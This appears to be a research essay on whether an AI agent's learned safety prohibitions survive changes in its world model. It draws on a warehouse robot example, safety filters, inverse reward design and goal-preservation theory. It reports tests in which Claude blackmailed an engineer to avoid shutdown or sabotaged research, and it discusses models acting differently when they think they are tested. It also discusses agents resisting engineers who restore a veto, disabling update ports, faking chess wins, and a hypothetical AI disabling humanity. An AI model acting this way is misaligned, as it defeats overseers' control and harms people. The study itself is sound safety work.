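Suppose the designers teach the warehouse robot not to hit people by placing padded dummies in the aisles and penalising each collision. After training, the robot hits someone in one of every 10,000 encounters. With 50 encounters a day, it receives a penalty about once every 200 days. If it makes 400 deliveries a day, it collects 80,000 delivery rewards in that time. Whatever concepts the robot uses for deliveries will keep up with changes in its world model, but the prohibition will still depend on concepts from months ago. The prohibition's weights may stay exactly as they were, like those of a fixed probe, because disuse doesn't make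 the prohibition fade.

Suppose the robot loses the old concepts behind both its deliveries and its prohibition, and relearns each in seven lessons, as in the example. Relearning deliveries might mean seven late pallets, but relearning the prohibition would mean seven collisions.

The prohibition sends the robot the long way around whenever someone is in aisle 4, but these detours do little to reinforce it. Many learning methods strengthen an action only if it brings more reward than predicted. The detour is slower than the direct route, so if the robot compares each delivery with the average of all its deliveries, every detour slightly weakens the prohibition that caused it. If the robot compares a detour only with other deliveries made when someone was in the aisle, nearly all of which were also detours, the result is close to the average and the robot learns almost nothing.

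A prohibition is more likely to keep working when the agent's concepts change if the agent also needs the trigger concept for another purpose. To plan its routes, the robot has to predict how people walk, so ordinary prediction errors will keep some concept of a person up to date without any collisions. That would help a prohibition that depends on the same concept. It probably wouldn't help one that depends on "person carrying something fragile", because the robot seldom needs that distinction for its deliveries.

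Designers could also give the robot practice by continuing to stage or simulate encounters with dummies after every change to the model. A robot that passes learns little, but one whose prohibition has lapsed will hit a dummy and receive the penalty before it hits a person. Rewarding the robot each time it keeps its distance from someone would provide daily practice without any failures, but the robot might then choose routes with more people to collect the reward.

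### When the agent learns what it is

One of the open questions Turner lists about the diamond story is "How do we avoid catastrophic ontological shift during jumps in reflectivity". These jumps are periods in which an agent rapidly learns to model itself. Turner imagines an AI that believes it is a robot with a body and then discovers that it is running on many machines across a server farm. A value such as being near diamonds might no longer become active, because it is unclear what "near" means for such a system. Turner expected more thinking to resolve this question.

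The problem affects some values less than others. The AI in the story ends up with separate shards for producing diamonds, being near them and seeing them. "Near" and "seeing" refer to the agent's own position, but whether something is a diamond doesn't depend on where the agent is, so the discovery should have less effect on the value of producing them.

A prohibition learned from experience may well refer to the agent itself. The warehouse robot received its penalties when its own body struck a dummy. Suppose it learns that it is a program on a server that steers twelve trucks. "Don't let my body hit anyone" might now cover all twelve trucks, only the truck it was trained on, or nothing, since a server doesn't move. All three readings fit the training cases, so the prohibition has become ambiguous, although the concept of a person hasn't changed. Designers could reduce the risk by training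 the robot on collisions involving several trucks under its control, seen from different viewpoints.

### Reflection and conflicting values

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised several objections to the diamond story. Soares expected training to produce many values related to diamonds, such as a liking for glittering things or for stones cut in a certain style. Soares worried more about what would happen to these values once the AI became intelligent enough to examine them and resolve their conflicts.

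Many values are active only in a narrow range of situations, and an agent can remove the resulting inconsistency in more than one way. Soares pointed out that people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might resolve the inconsistency by deciding to care more about people who are out of sight, or less about people in front of them. The stronger feeling doesn't necessarily determine the outcome. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and decide on reflection that the unease is justified.

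Turner replied that an agent motivated mainly by diamonds has a simple reason to keep that motivation. Adopting values that lead to fewer diamonds is a plan that leads to fewer diamonds, so the agent will reject it. Turner agreed that the outcome of reflection could be sensitive to details and that the subject needs a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. Turner added that to survive, a shard must be active while the agent reflects, as well as having a strong influence in its own context.

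That last condition is hard for many prohibitions to meet. The prohibition in Soares's example is very strong face to face and much weaker from the air. When the warehouse robot considers how to make its values more consistent, nobody is standing in front of a pallet. A prohibition that responds only to people on the current route then has nothing to bid against, and the shards for fast delivery may determine the outcome without it.

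Another participant in the discussion compared such shards to the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it. A reflective person treats the urge as a quirk to plan around and doesn't conclude that eating ice cream is morally valuable. The participant expected many of an AI's safety properties to be similar urges, peripheral to its thinking. Someone else proposed training the agent while it reflects, by setting up situations in which it examines its values and rewarding it for reaching the conclusion its designers want. This would at least train the prohibition in the context where it might be lost, though the agent could also learn to state the right conclusion without acting on it.

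### Ontological crises in humans

Turner regards people as the best evidence for shard theory but notes that AI systems learn differently. People have also been through ontology shifts. Physics has replaced solid objects with atoms and then with quantum states, yet most people who know this still refuse to kill.

The computer engineer Wei Dai compares them with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, and its goal refers to them. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The goal function no longer receives the inputs it needs, and the robot crashes.

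According to Dai, people don't crash because they never fully switch to a physics-based model. They keep an everyday model of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and their values still refer to it. They add a few rules for when to consult physics. They can therefore refuse to cause pain without working out which movements of particles amount to it. Dai calls this clever but doubts it would work in a future where people might have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

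If Dai is right, people are poor evidence that a learned prohibition can move to new concepts, because their own prohibition has stayed with the old ones. Their example does suggest that an agent could avoid the move by keeping its old concepts. A warehouse robot could plan with its occupancy model and keep the old grid model running for the prohibition to use. This works as long as the old model can describe the plans the robot considers, but the grid model could never represent boxes sliding off a pallet.

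In a later discussion, one commenter argued that people keep their goals through ontology shifts very easily, pointing out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. But these students still use the everyday model outside their coursework, whereas the warehouse robot plans every delivery with its new model.

Another commenter answered that losing belief in an all-powerful creator can certainly change someone's goals. Dai had earlier questioned whether this is much of an ontological crisis, since a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from one of people and matter. We think both are right, and that what happens to a prohibition depends on its trigger concept. Someone who stops believing in God may see no reason to keep a rule against blasphemy, because nothing in their new ontology counts as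 blasphemy, but a rule against killing can continue much as before, because their new ontology still includes other people.

More radical shifts could threaten even that rule. One commenter on Dai's article joked about a murderer who argues that nothing really exists, so nonexistent hands could not have killed nonexistent people. The commenter's reply was to tell it to the nonexistent prison walls. The murderer's argument resembles a lapsed veto, because the rule against killing is intact but nothing in the murderer's ontology counts as a person. The reply points to one reason human prohibitions keep working, which is that other people enforce them whatever the offender believes.

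People also practice applying their prohibitions without violating them. Most people never kill anyone, but they hear about killings in the news, read about them in novels and argue about whether a particular one was justified. Each time, they apply the prohibition using the concepts they have then. A robot that learns only from its own collisions has no similar practice, but designers can give a language model stories and arguments of this kind.

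### Trained restrictions in language models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would do something seriously wrong in fictional situations, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. In the tests, the model acted on its own and used tools, and it often broke the restrictions it had learned in conversation.

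Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptations similar to those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
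| The same, with reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row shows the model behaving well in a situation much like the test, but the improvement was small. Adding the reasons helped far more. The advice examples differ most from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger about the model's own temptations, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

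In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This is encouraging for a prohibition that an agent almost never has to use, because designers can reinforce it with discussion and fiction without waiting for the agent to break it.

One of their tests, on research sabotage, bears on Turner's question about self-models. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. The restriction on sabotage appears to depend partly on the model's idea of who is acting, so a change in that idea might weaken the restriction even if the model's concept of sabotage stayed the same.

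Documents can also influence what a model learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before giving them examples of it. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. An explanation of what a prohibition is for might therefore steer an agent towards the right reading of it when the agent's concepts splinter, but the designers would need to understand that purpose well enough to write the explanation.

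Results this good are not typical. Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data to find the ones that worked. They too found that training directly on the tested behaviour gave a narrow improvement.

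There is also some doubt about what the tests measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes them as proxies and calls their relevance to unfamiliar situations a central research question. A model may recognise that it is in a test and act on its guess about the test's purpose. In one OpenAI study, models that did this often obeyed warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, so tests can underestimate a restriction's strength as well as overestimate it.

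Both Anthropic accounts concern new situations, not new concepts. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained to recognise forks, which may fail on a wooden one with two tines. The network still has its concept of a fork. Claude likewise had a concept of blackmail before and after the extra training, and the experiments tested whether it would refrain from blackmail in a new setting.

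Kutasov and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of later changes to a model. They trained a smaller model on the constitution, then continued with reinforcement learning, and the improvement lasted. However, the reinforcement learning tasks they chose also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the model was still being trained to follow its restrictions. For a rarely used prohibition, it would be more informative to leave out such tasks, train the model heavily on other things, and then test whether it still refused.

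## What to do when the veto cannot be evaluated

Every method described so far can leave a veto without a usable answer. A search may find no match, a translation may fit badly, or two readings of "person" may lead to different verdicts on a plan. A veto that can only return "blocked" or "clear" must still return one of them, and the warehouse veto returned "clear" when its list of objects was empty. Designers can add a third result, "undefined", and decide in advance what the robot does when the veto returns it.

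### Three answers and three policies

For each predicted state, the labelling function *f* would return "person", "no person" or "undefined". The veto blocks a plan if any state contains a person on the route, clears it only if every state is free of people, and otherwise returns "undefined". A predicted collision therefore blocks a plan even if *f* cannot label the other states, and a single unlabelled state prevents a plan from being cleared.

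The hard part is getting *f* to return "undefined" when it should, because an empty list could mean an empty aisle or a model that has no objects. One easy check is to query something that must be there. The grid model always listed the robot itself, so if a list of the whole floor omits the robot, the query has stopped working. This check would miss a partial match, such as a function that finds people walking but not people standing still.

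When the veto cannot be evaluated for a plan, the robot could permit the plan (failing open), block it (failing closed), or refer it to a person. Failing open leaves people as unprotected as a lapsed veto does, although the log would at least show "undefined" from the first day.

If undefined plans are rare, asking a person is usually best. For example, a needless block (a late pallet) might count as a loss of 1, hitting someone as 10,000, and the staff time for a question as 0.2. If an undefined route has a 1% chance of hitting someone, the expected loss is 100 for permitting it, 0.99 for blocking it, and 0.2 for asking, provided that the person answers correctly.

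After a deep ontology shift, undefined plans are common. If 95% of the robot's 400 daily deliveries become undefined, a veto that fails closed lets through 20. Referring the other 380 to a supervisor, at a minute each, takes more than six hours a day, and by the afternoon the supervisor will probably be approving routes without looking. Without those referrals, the robot has a better world model but makes few deliveries. The easiest way for the managers to restore deliveries is to switch off the veto, so a veto that blocks nearly everything may not stay installed for long.

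Even routine revisions can disrupt an agent. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, updates to the shield lowered the agent's performance in three environments, although it recovered as the agent adapted.

Failing closed also requires a safe way to stop, because a robot that halts in front of a fire exit creates a new danger. A restricted mode would help with both problems. Rules about motor commands and sensor readings still work after the robot's concepts change, so it could carry out plans the veto cannot evaluate by moving slowly, with gentle braking and a strict limit on bumper force. It would make fewer deliveries, but the managers would have less reason to remove the veto.

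### Filters that treat unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Some robots with learned world models already have a filter that fails closed. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of why they need one. A model learned to predict a simulated car's movements from data in which the car never entered a forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A filter that trusted this prediction would have let the car proceed.

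Their filter, UNISafe, adds several predictors that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. If their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the outcome as a failure. Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

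| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure doesn't separate gaps in what the model has learned from ordinary randomness. It prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

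The threshold also has to be set correctly. In a test with a simulated car, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter flagged from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using familiar data, which limits false alarms on such data but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch anything unfamiliar.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a case that UNISafe didn't catch. Their simulated car drove onto a slippery patch that made it go one and a half times as fast as its model predicted. UNISafe's predictors all made similar errors, so their predictions agreed, and the car crashed. On a robot-arm task with a deliberately mismatched model, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

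Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. After large errors, it considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and acts on the worst of them. On the robot-arm task, it had the highest success rate under the mismatch and far fewer failures than the filters without a working error signal. The method reacts to errors after they appear and has no formal guarantee of safety.

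Neither disagreement among the predictors nor prediction error would reveal a lapsed veto. The warehouse robot adopted its occupancy model because it predicts better, so the predictors would probably agree and the errors would shrink just as the veto stopped working. A model can correctly predict everything that happens on the floor and still contain nothing that *f* can label as a person. Deciding when to return "undefined" therefore requires checks on the labelling function as well as on the model's predictions.

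### Becoming more cautious as readings diverge

Armstrong argues that many conservative AI designs have a setting for how cautious to be but no good rule for choosing it. His proposal for splintered concepts bases caution on the concepts themselves, so that an agent becomes conservative when its reward has several natural continuations that disagree, and very conservative when they disagree a lot.

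The agent has to check explicitly whether the veto can still be evaluated. AIXI, the theoretical universal agent, would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some programs to others. It does the same after every observation, so nothing in its calculations would mark this change as a reason for caution.

Armstrong describes his design as very similar to inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, and the engineer never thinks about lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot cannot infer from the reward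 function whether lava is good or bad.

Formally, they assume that if the true reward is *w*\*, the designer writes the reward *w̃* with a probability proportional to

exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from *w̃* to a distribution over true rewards. Say it ends up with three equally likely weights for lava: −10, 0 and +10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average drives straight across. A robot that plans for the worst case uses −10 and goes around.

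In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that planned for the worst case entered it less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had only raw measurements and no feature for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into the known types. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robots had to infer the true reward from the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out what they should be uncertain about.

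Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a reward is meaningful only relative to another. If staying put scores zero under every candidate reward, the robot stays put when the candidates disagree enough, so it fails closed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing plans with typical behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related choice between taking the worst case separately for each state and taking it for the whole route.

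Inverse reward design assumes that the robot has suitable features but is unsure which reward the designer meant. Armstrong focuses more on cases where the reward is known but its features have become uncertain, which is closer to a veto's problem after an ontology shift. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reasonable approximation of the true reward among its candidates. A robot that described terrain only by colour values would probably have no such candidate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also represents the designer's reward as a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, by hand or by earlier learning.

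For a veto, the robot could increase its caution in steps. If two readings of "person" give different results for one route in 500, blocking those routes would prevent less than one delivery a day. If they differ on a third of all routes, the robot should switch to its restricted mode and call someone. But a robot that has found only one reading will detect no difference, even if that reading is wrong.

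Worst-case planning also makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

### The regress in asking people

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Even a 99.9% chance at each of 100 steps gives only about a 90% chance overall. The goal is for the agent to eventually do almost as well as its mentor while asking for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps.

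An ontology shift could make cases that the agent had already settled undefined again. It could also prevent the agent's queries from reaching its mentor, because a real agent may have to find the mentor using its world model. The mathematical model avoids this problem by treating a query as a basic action that always reaches the mentor.

Suppose the warehouse robot has the rule "if a plan is undefined, ask the supervisor and wait for approval". In the grid model, the supervisor was an object of type "person" with a certain badge, and approval was an event involving that object. The occupancy model contains neither, so "has the supervisor approved?" is also undefined. The rule can't resolve this because it tells the robot to refer undefined questions to the supervisor.

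The robot might instead attach "approval" to the wrong thing. If every past approval turned on a green light on a tablet, the robot could rebind the concept to the light. A route that knocks the tablet against a shelf and turns on the light would then count as approved.

One suggestion is to define the programmers as the agents who caused the AI's code to exist. An AI whose new model represents causes might still be able to identify them. But this description is ambiguous, as pointers usually are, because the people who wrote the code's software libraries and the company that paid for it also helped cause it to exist.

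Designers can avoid the regress by keeping the request and the reply out of the world model. When the veto returns "undefined", a simple circuit could cut power to the motors and sound a buzzer until someone turns a key. The robot doesn't need a concept of a supervisor for this to work. The key is only a proxy for approval, since anyone holding it can turn it. Designers therefore have to protect it by ordinary means, such as keeping it out of the robot's reach.

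The supervisor also has to understand the question. The robot can show its planned path on the current camera image, which needs no translation. Showing what it expects thirty seconds later is harder, because the new model predicts patches of occupancy rather than pictures. A person can judge those patches only after another translation, which may be wrong too. If the question is whether the veto should cover a borderline case that people have never settled, the supervisor may have no better answer than the robot.

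### A gate on model changes

Designers can reduce the number of plans the veto cannot evaluate by requiring a new model to pass a test before the veto uses it. A commenter in an online discussion of ontological crises suggested something similar for goals. The agent would restate its values in a new ontology only once it had a mapping under which questions of value had the same answers in both ontologies. Until it found one, it would keep using the old ontology for its values.

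For the warehouse veto, the gate could work like this:

1. The old grid model keeps running, and every plan still has to pass the old veto.
2. The robot runs a bank of labelled cases through both models. Each case contains sensor recordings, the motor commands that followed, and people's judgment of whether the outcome was forbidden.
3. The new model takes over the veto only if the labels from both models match people's judgments throughout the bank.

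The task modules can plan with the new model in the meantime, as long as they express each plan as motor commands that the old model can also simulate. The bank of test cases needs both forbidden and harmless cases, so that a function that blocks everything or blocks nothing will fail. Designers can stage the forbidden cases with padded dummies.

If the new labelling function misses a fraction *m* of forbidden cases, its chance of catching all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest *m* that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

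*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300, this gives about 1%. Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/*n*. With one miss in the 300 cases, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

At a 1% miss rate, a robot that meets people 50 times a day would fail to detect someone every two days on average. To bring the bound on the miss rate down to one in 10,000, the designers would need about 30,000 forbidden cases without a miss.

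The cases also have to be independent. If the function tends to recognise either all of a worker's clips or none, 300 clips of 20 workers may be little better than 20 cases, for which the bound is 14%. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the bank. If ten of the 300 clips show people in wheelchairs, a function with a perfect score could still miss 26% of people in wheelchairs.

Repeated attempts weaken the result further. A function that misses 1% of people has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 cases by luck. If the designers try 20 such functions, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Designers who adjust the function after a failure therefore need fresh cases for the final test.

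All of this assumes that the agent doesn't remove or bypass the gate. Even then, the bank can't cover situations that only the new model can describe. The grid model can't represent boxes sliding off a pallet when the robot brakes. If designers add a recording of this to the bank, the old model will label it "clear" and the new one may correctly label it "blocked". A gate that requires the two models to agree would then reject the new model for a correct label. If the designers drop that requirement for this case, they can still compare the new model with people's judgment, but the old model no longer provides a check.

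Often nobody will have recorded the accident, because people learn about the danger from the new model. The designers could search for plans for which the two models predict very different outcomes, and ask people to label those plans before the switch. This should find some of the new dangers, but not those that people can't recognise from the new model's predictions.

Designers could also keep the old veto after the switch and block a plan if either veto fires. This protects against some mistakes in the new labelling function, but it also blocks more plans needlessly. The old model would still need updating, because its predictions will get worse once staff rearrange the shelves.

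### Constraints that adapt to new conditions

Several recent methods revise a safety rule while the agent is working, but they mostly address changes in the environment, such as heavier traffic, rather than changes in the agent's concepts.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, which adjusts the safety limits of a simulated car as it merges onto a highway. The system tracks and forecasts traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise, and uses the forecasts to set limits such as the minimum gap to the car in front. It also compares how fast conditions are changing with how fast the agent has recently adapted, and tightens the limits if the agent can't keep up.

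LILAC+ also divides a total allowance for unsafe events over the remaining steps. With an allowance of *B* and *N* steps left, the limit for one step is roughly

(*B*/*N*) / (1 + α*R* + β max(0, ρ − 1)),

where *R* is the forecast risk, ρ is the required speed of adaptation divided by the achievable speed, and α and β are weights. If *B* = 10 and *N* = 100, the limit in calm conditions is 0.1. If the risk term adds 1 and the speed term adds 0.5, it drops to 0.04.

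Under strongly changing conditions, the car averaged 165.10 violations with no constraints, 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with LILAC+. Its reward was 177.56, 119.48 and 109.70, respectively. Fixed constraints therefore prevented most of the violations, and adaptation removed about two-thirds of those that remained. Tomashevskiy states that the safety properties depend on accurate forecasts, correctly built constraints, a valid division of the allowance, limited change over the forecast period, and at least one safe action or fallback. In the experiments, the system read the current conditions from the simulator, which made accurate forecasts easier to achieve.

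*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also by Tomashevskiy, goes further with a method that learns its own description of the conditions, typically a list of 8 to 32 numbers, so it can respond to a condition that nobody has named. When conditions changed often, the collision rate was 17.52% without a safety layer, 6.72% with a fixed constraint and 0.21% with the full method. If the method finds no safe action, it uses a conservative fallback, such as braking while staying in lane.

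But the definition of danger stays fixed. The method computes the car's safety margin as

min over surrounding vehicles *j* of [distance to *j* − (*d*₀ + *hv*)],

where *v* is the car's speed and *d*₀ and *h* set the safe distance. If a new model had no list of vehicles, there would be nothing to take the minimum of. By the usual mathematical convention, the minimum of an empty list is infinity, so the car would appear to have unlimited room in every direction.

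*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) surveys methods that learn the shield's safety model instead of receiving it in advance. In one, a neural network learns an internal representation that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. This is closer to forming a new concept, but the network still needs some indication of which actions were unsafe. After an ontology shift, someone would have to supply that information again.

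AutoSpec (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises safety rules that experts wrote for language-model agents, using records of the agents' actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the records that the rules misclassify, identifies the predicates (yes-or-no properties of an action) that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms, and edits the rules accordingly. In the paper's example, a rule that flags every network call wrongly flags nine package-manager scripts, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials by an indirect route, so AutoSpec adds a second condition that flags any script that reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

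The revised rules cut false alarms from 31 to 2 and missed dangers from 1 to 0 on programs that agents ran. On simulated household robots, they cut missed dangers from 35 to 3 but raised false alarms from 0 to 4. F1, which combines both kinds of error, rose from 0.698 to 0.980 for the programs and from 0.493 to 0.933 for the robots. In a separate test on new tasks, the rules still missed about 8% of the dangerous programs and 11% of the dangerous robot behaviour.

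Those rates are too high for a veto against serious harm. When choosing between edits, AutoSpec also picks the rules with the best F1 and breaks ties in favour of fewer false alarms, whereas designers of a veto would want AutoSpec to minimise missed dangers first.

AutoSpec can only recombine the predicates it is given. Each domain has a library of 16 to 24, such as "near a danger zone" or "carrying liquid", and each predicate is a small program that people wrote. If an ontology shift made every predicate return "false", any rule built from them would block either every plan or none, no matter how AutoSpec edited it. Ma and colleagues point out that the cases AutoSpec fails to resolve show where a new predicate would help, but a person still has to write it.

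## Whether a self-modifying agent would repair its own veto

In most of the repairs so far, people store the test cases, write the labelling function or answer the robot's questions. An agent that can change its own software could do much of this work itself. We think such an agent usually wouldn't protect its vetoes, even though a well-known argument holds that it would protect its goals.

### The argument that agents keep their goals

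Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain why in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Suppose a system always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It would make fewer paperclips with a different goal, so the change is bad by the standard of its present goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a few exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

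Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Their agent can use any action to give itself a new utility function or a new policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. They conclude that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by the utility function it has now. They compare three kinds of agent:

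| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects future actions to come from | Attitude to modifying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, wins half its games, and discounts each later game by a factor of 0.9. Its future is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The hedonistic agent values the future after the change at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it types the command. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing as before, so it values both futures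 at 5 and might type the command by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its later self will have no reason to play well. If that later self won one game in a hundred, the future would be worth only 0.1 by the present utility function, so the realistic agent leaves the bug alone.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. An ontology shift similarly changes a veto's input while leaving the rule intact.

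The theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may fall short of the best by up to ε. They show that after *t* steps the loss can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this worst case reaches 10, everything the agent could have gained, by step 67. Discounting is the cause. A modification that ruins everything from step 67 onwards costs less than 0.01 as seen from today, so the agent may accept it.

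Errors of knowledge do less damage than errors of optimisation. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by at most ε, the loss stays within 2ε/(1 − γ) however long it runs. This bound is of little use for a lapsed veto. A function that returns "clear" on a forbidden outcome can be wrong by the full range of utility, so ε = 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 20, twice the most the agent could lose.

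### When the utility function can't score the new states

Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover an ontology shift. Their utility function takes a history of actions and percepts as input, so it can score a sequence of chess moves and screen images regardless of which model the agent uses to predict them. They also let the agent modify its policy and utility function, but not the beliefs it uses to make predictions.

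De Blanc's agent has a utility function that takes states of the world model as input. Before a realistic agent of this kind adopts a new model, its utility function works, and it may predict that its later self will pursue the goal badly or not at all. It then has a good reason to translate the goal first or delay the switch. After the switch, its current utility function is undefined for everything it can predict, so the realistic calculation has no result. If the software fills the gap with a constant *c*, every course of action is worth *c*/(1 − γ), whether or not it includes a repair.

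So the agent has to make the repair in advance, and it may not see the need. The diamond maker in Yudkowsky's thought experiment could score only worlds made of classical atoms. In those worlds, its experiments would keep confirming classical physics, so it would never need a new definition of diamond. The repair would help only in quantum worlds, which its utility function can't distinguish from one another. An agent that switches models to save computation has more reason to make the repair, because it can expect to switch whichever physics is true.

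### Why a veto does not defend itself

Everitt and colleagues studied an agent with a single utility function. Below, we apply their result to an agent whose veto is a separate module.

Suppose the warehouse robot considers the plan "install the occupancy model tonight". Installing software moves no pallets, so the veto correctly clears the plan. In many agents the veto wouldn't check the update at all, because learning runs in the background and the agent never proposes it as a plan.

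The task modules have no reason to repair the veto. Suppose the robot's planner is realistic in Everitt's sense and its utility function counts deliveries. It will protect that function, but the veto isn't part of it. Say someone is in aisle 4 on 3% of trips, all 400 daily deliveries use that aisle, and a detour adds 25 seconds. A working veto would then cause 12 detours a day, adding five minutes in total. If testing a new labelling function requires two hours of driving past padded dummies, the robot would lose two hours of delivery time to the repair and then five minutes every day afterward. The goal-preservation argument therefore counts against the veto here. A realistic planner might even resist an engineer who tried to restore it.

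The planner may still have its own reasons to avoid people, since a collision interrupts deliveries. But these reasons act as a penalty, not a veto. If a collision would lose the planner an hour of work, it would accept a collision risk of up to about 0.7% to save 25 seconds.

The veto could block the switch if it checked the next month instead of the next minute and the grid model also predicted the robot's own later decisions. The predicted states would then include pallets moving through occupied cells. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, discusses moral rules with this wider scope, which require an agent to ensure that it doesn't kill innocent people, now or in the future. Such rules bring new dangers. In one of D'Alessandro's scenarios, an AI believes that creating new sentient beings is wrong and expects people to use it to help create vast numbers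 of them, so it exterminates or disables humanity to prevent this.

A veto can't propose an attack like that, but the task modules will search for any plan it permits. If the veto blocks every plan that lets engineers install the new model, a plan that starts by disabling the update port could pass. Small risks also add up over time. If the chance of a collision is one in 10,000 each day, a veto with a 5% threshold would block any plan that kept the robot in service for more than about 513 days, even with the old model.

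Some philosophers doubt that agents would protect even their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent doesn't fail to take a required means to a goal just by abandoning that goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she won't finish the wall, but she will no longer have the goal by then, so she never fails at a goal she still has. A critic in the discussion of the paper replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

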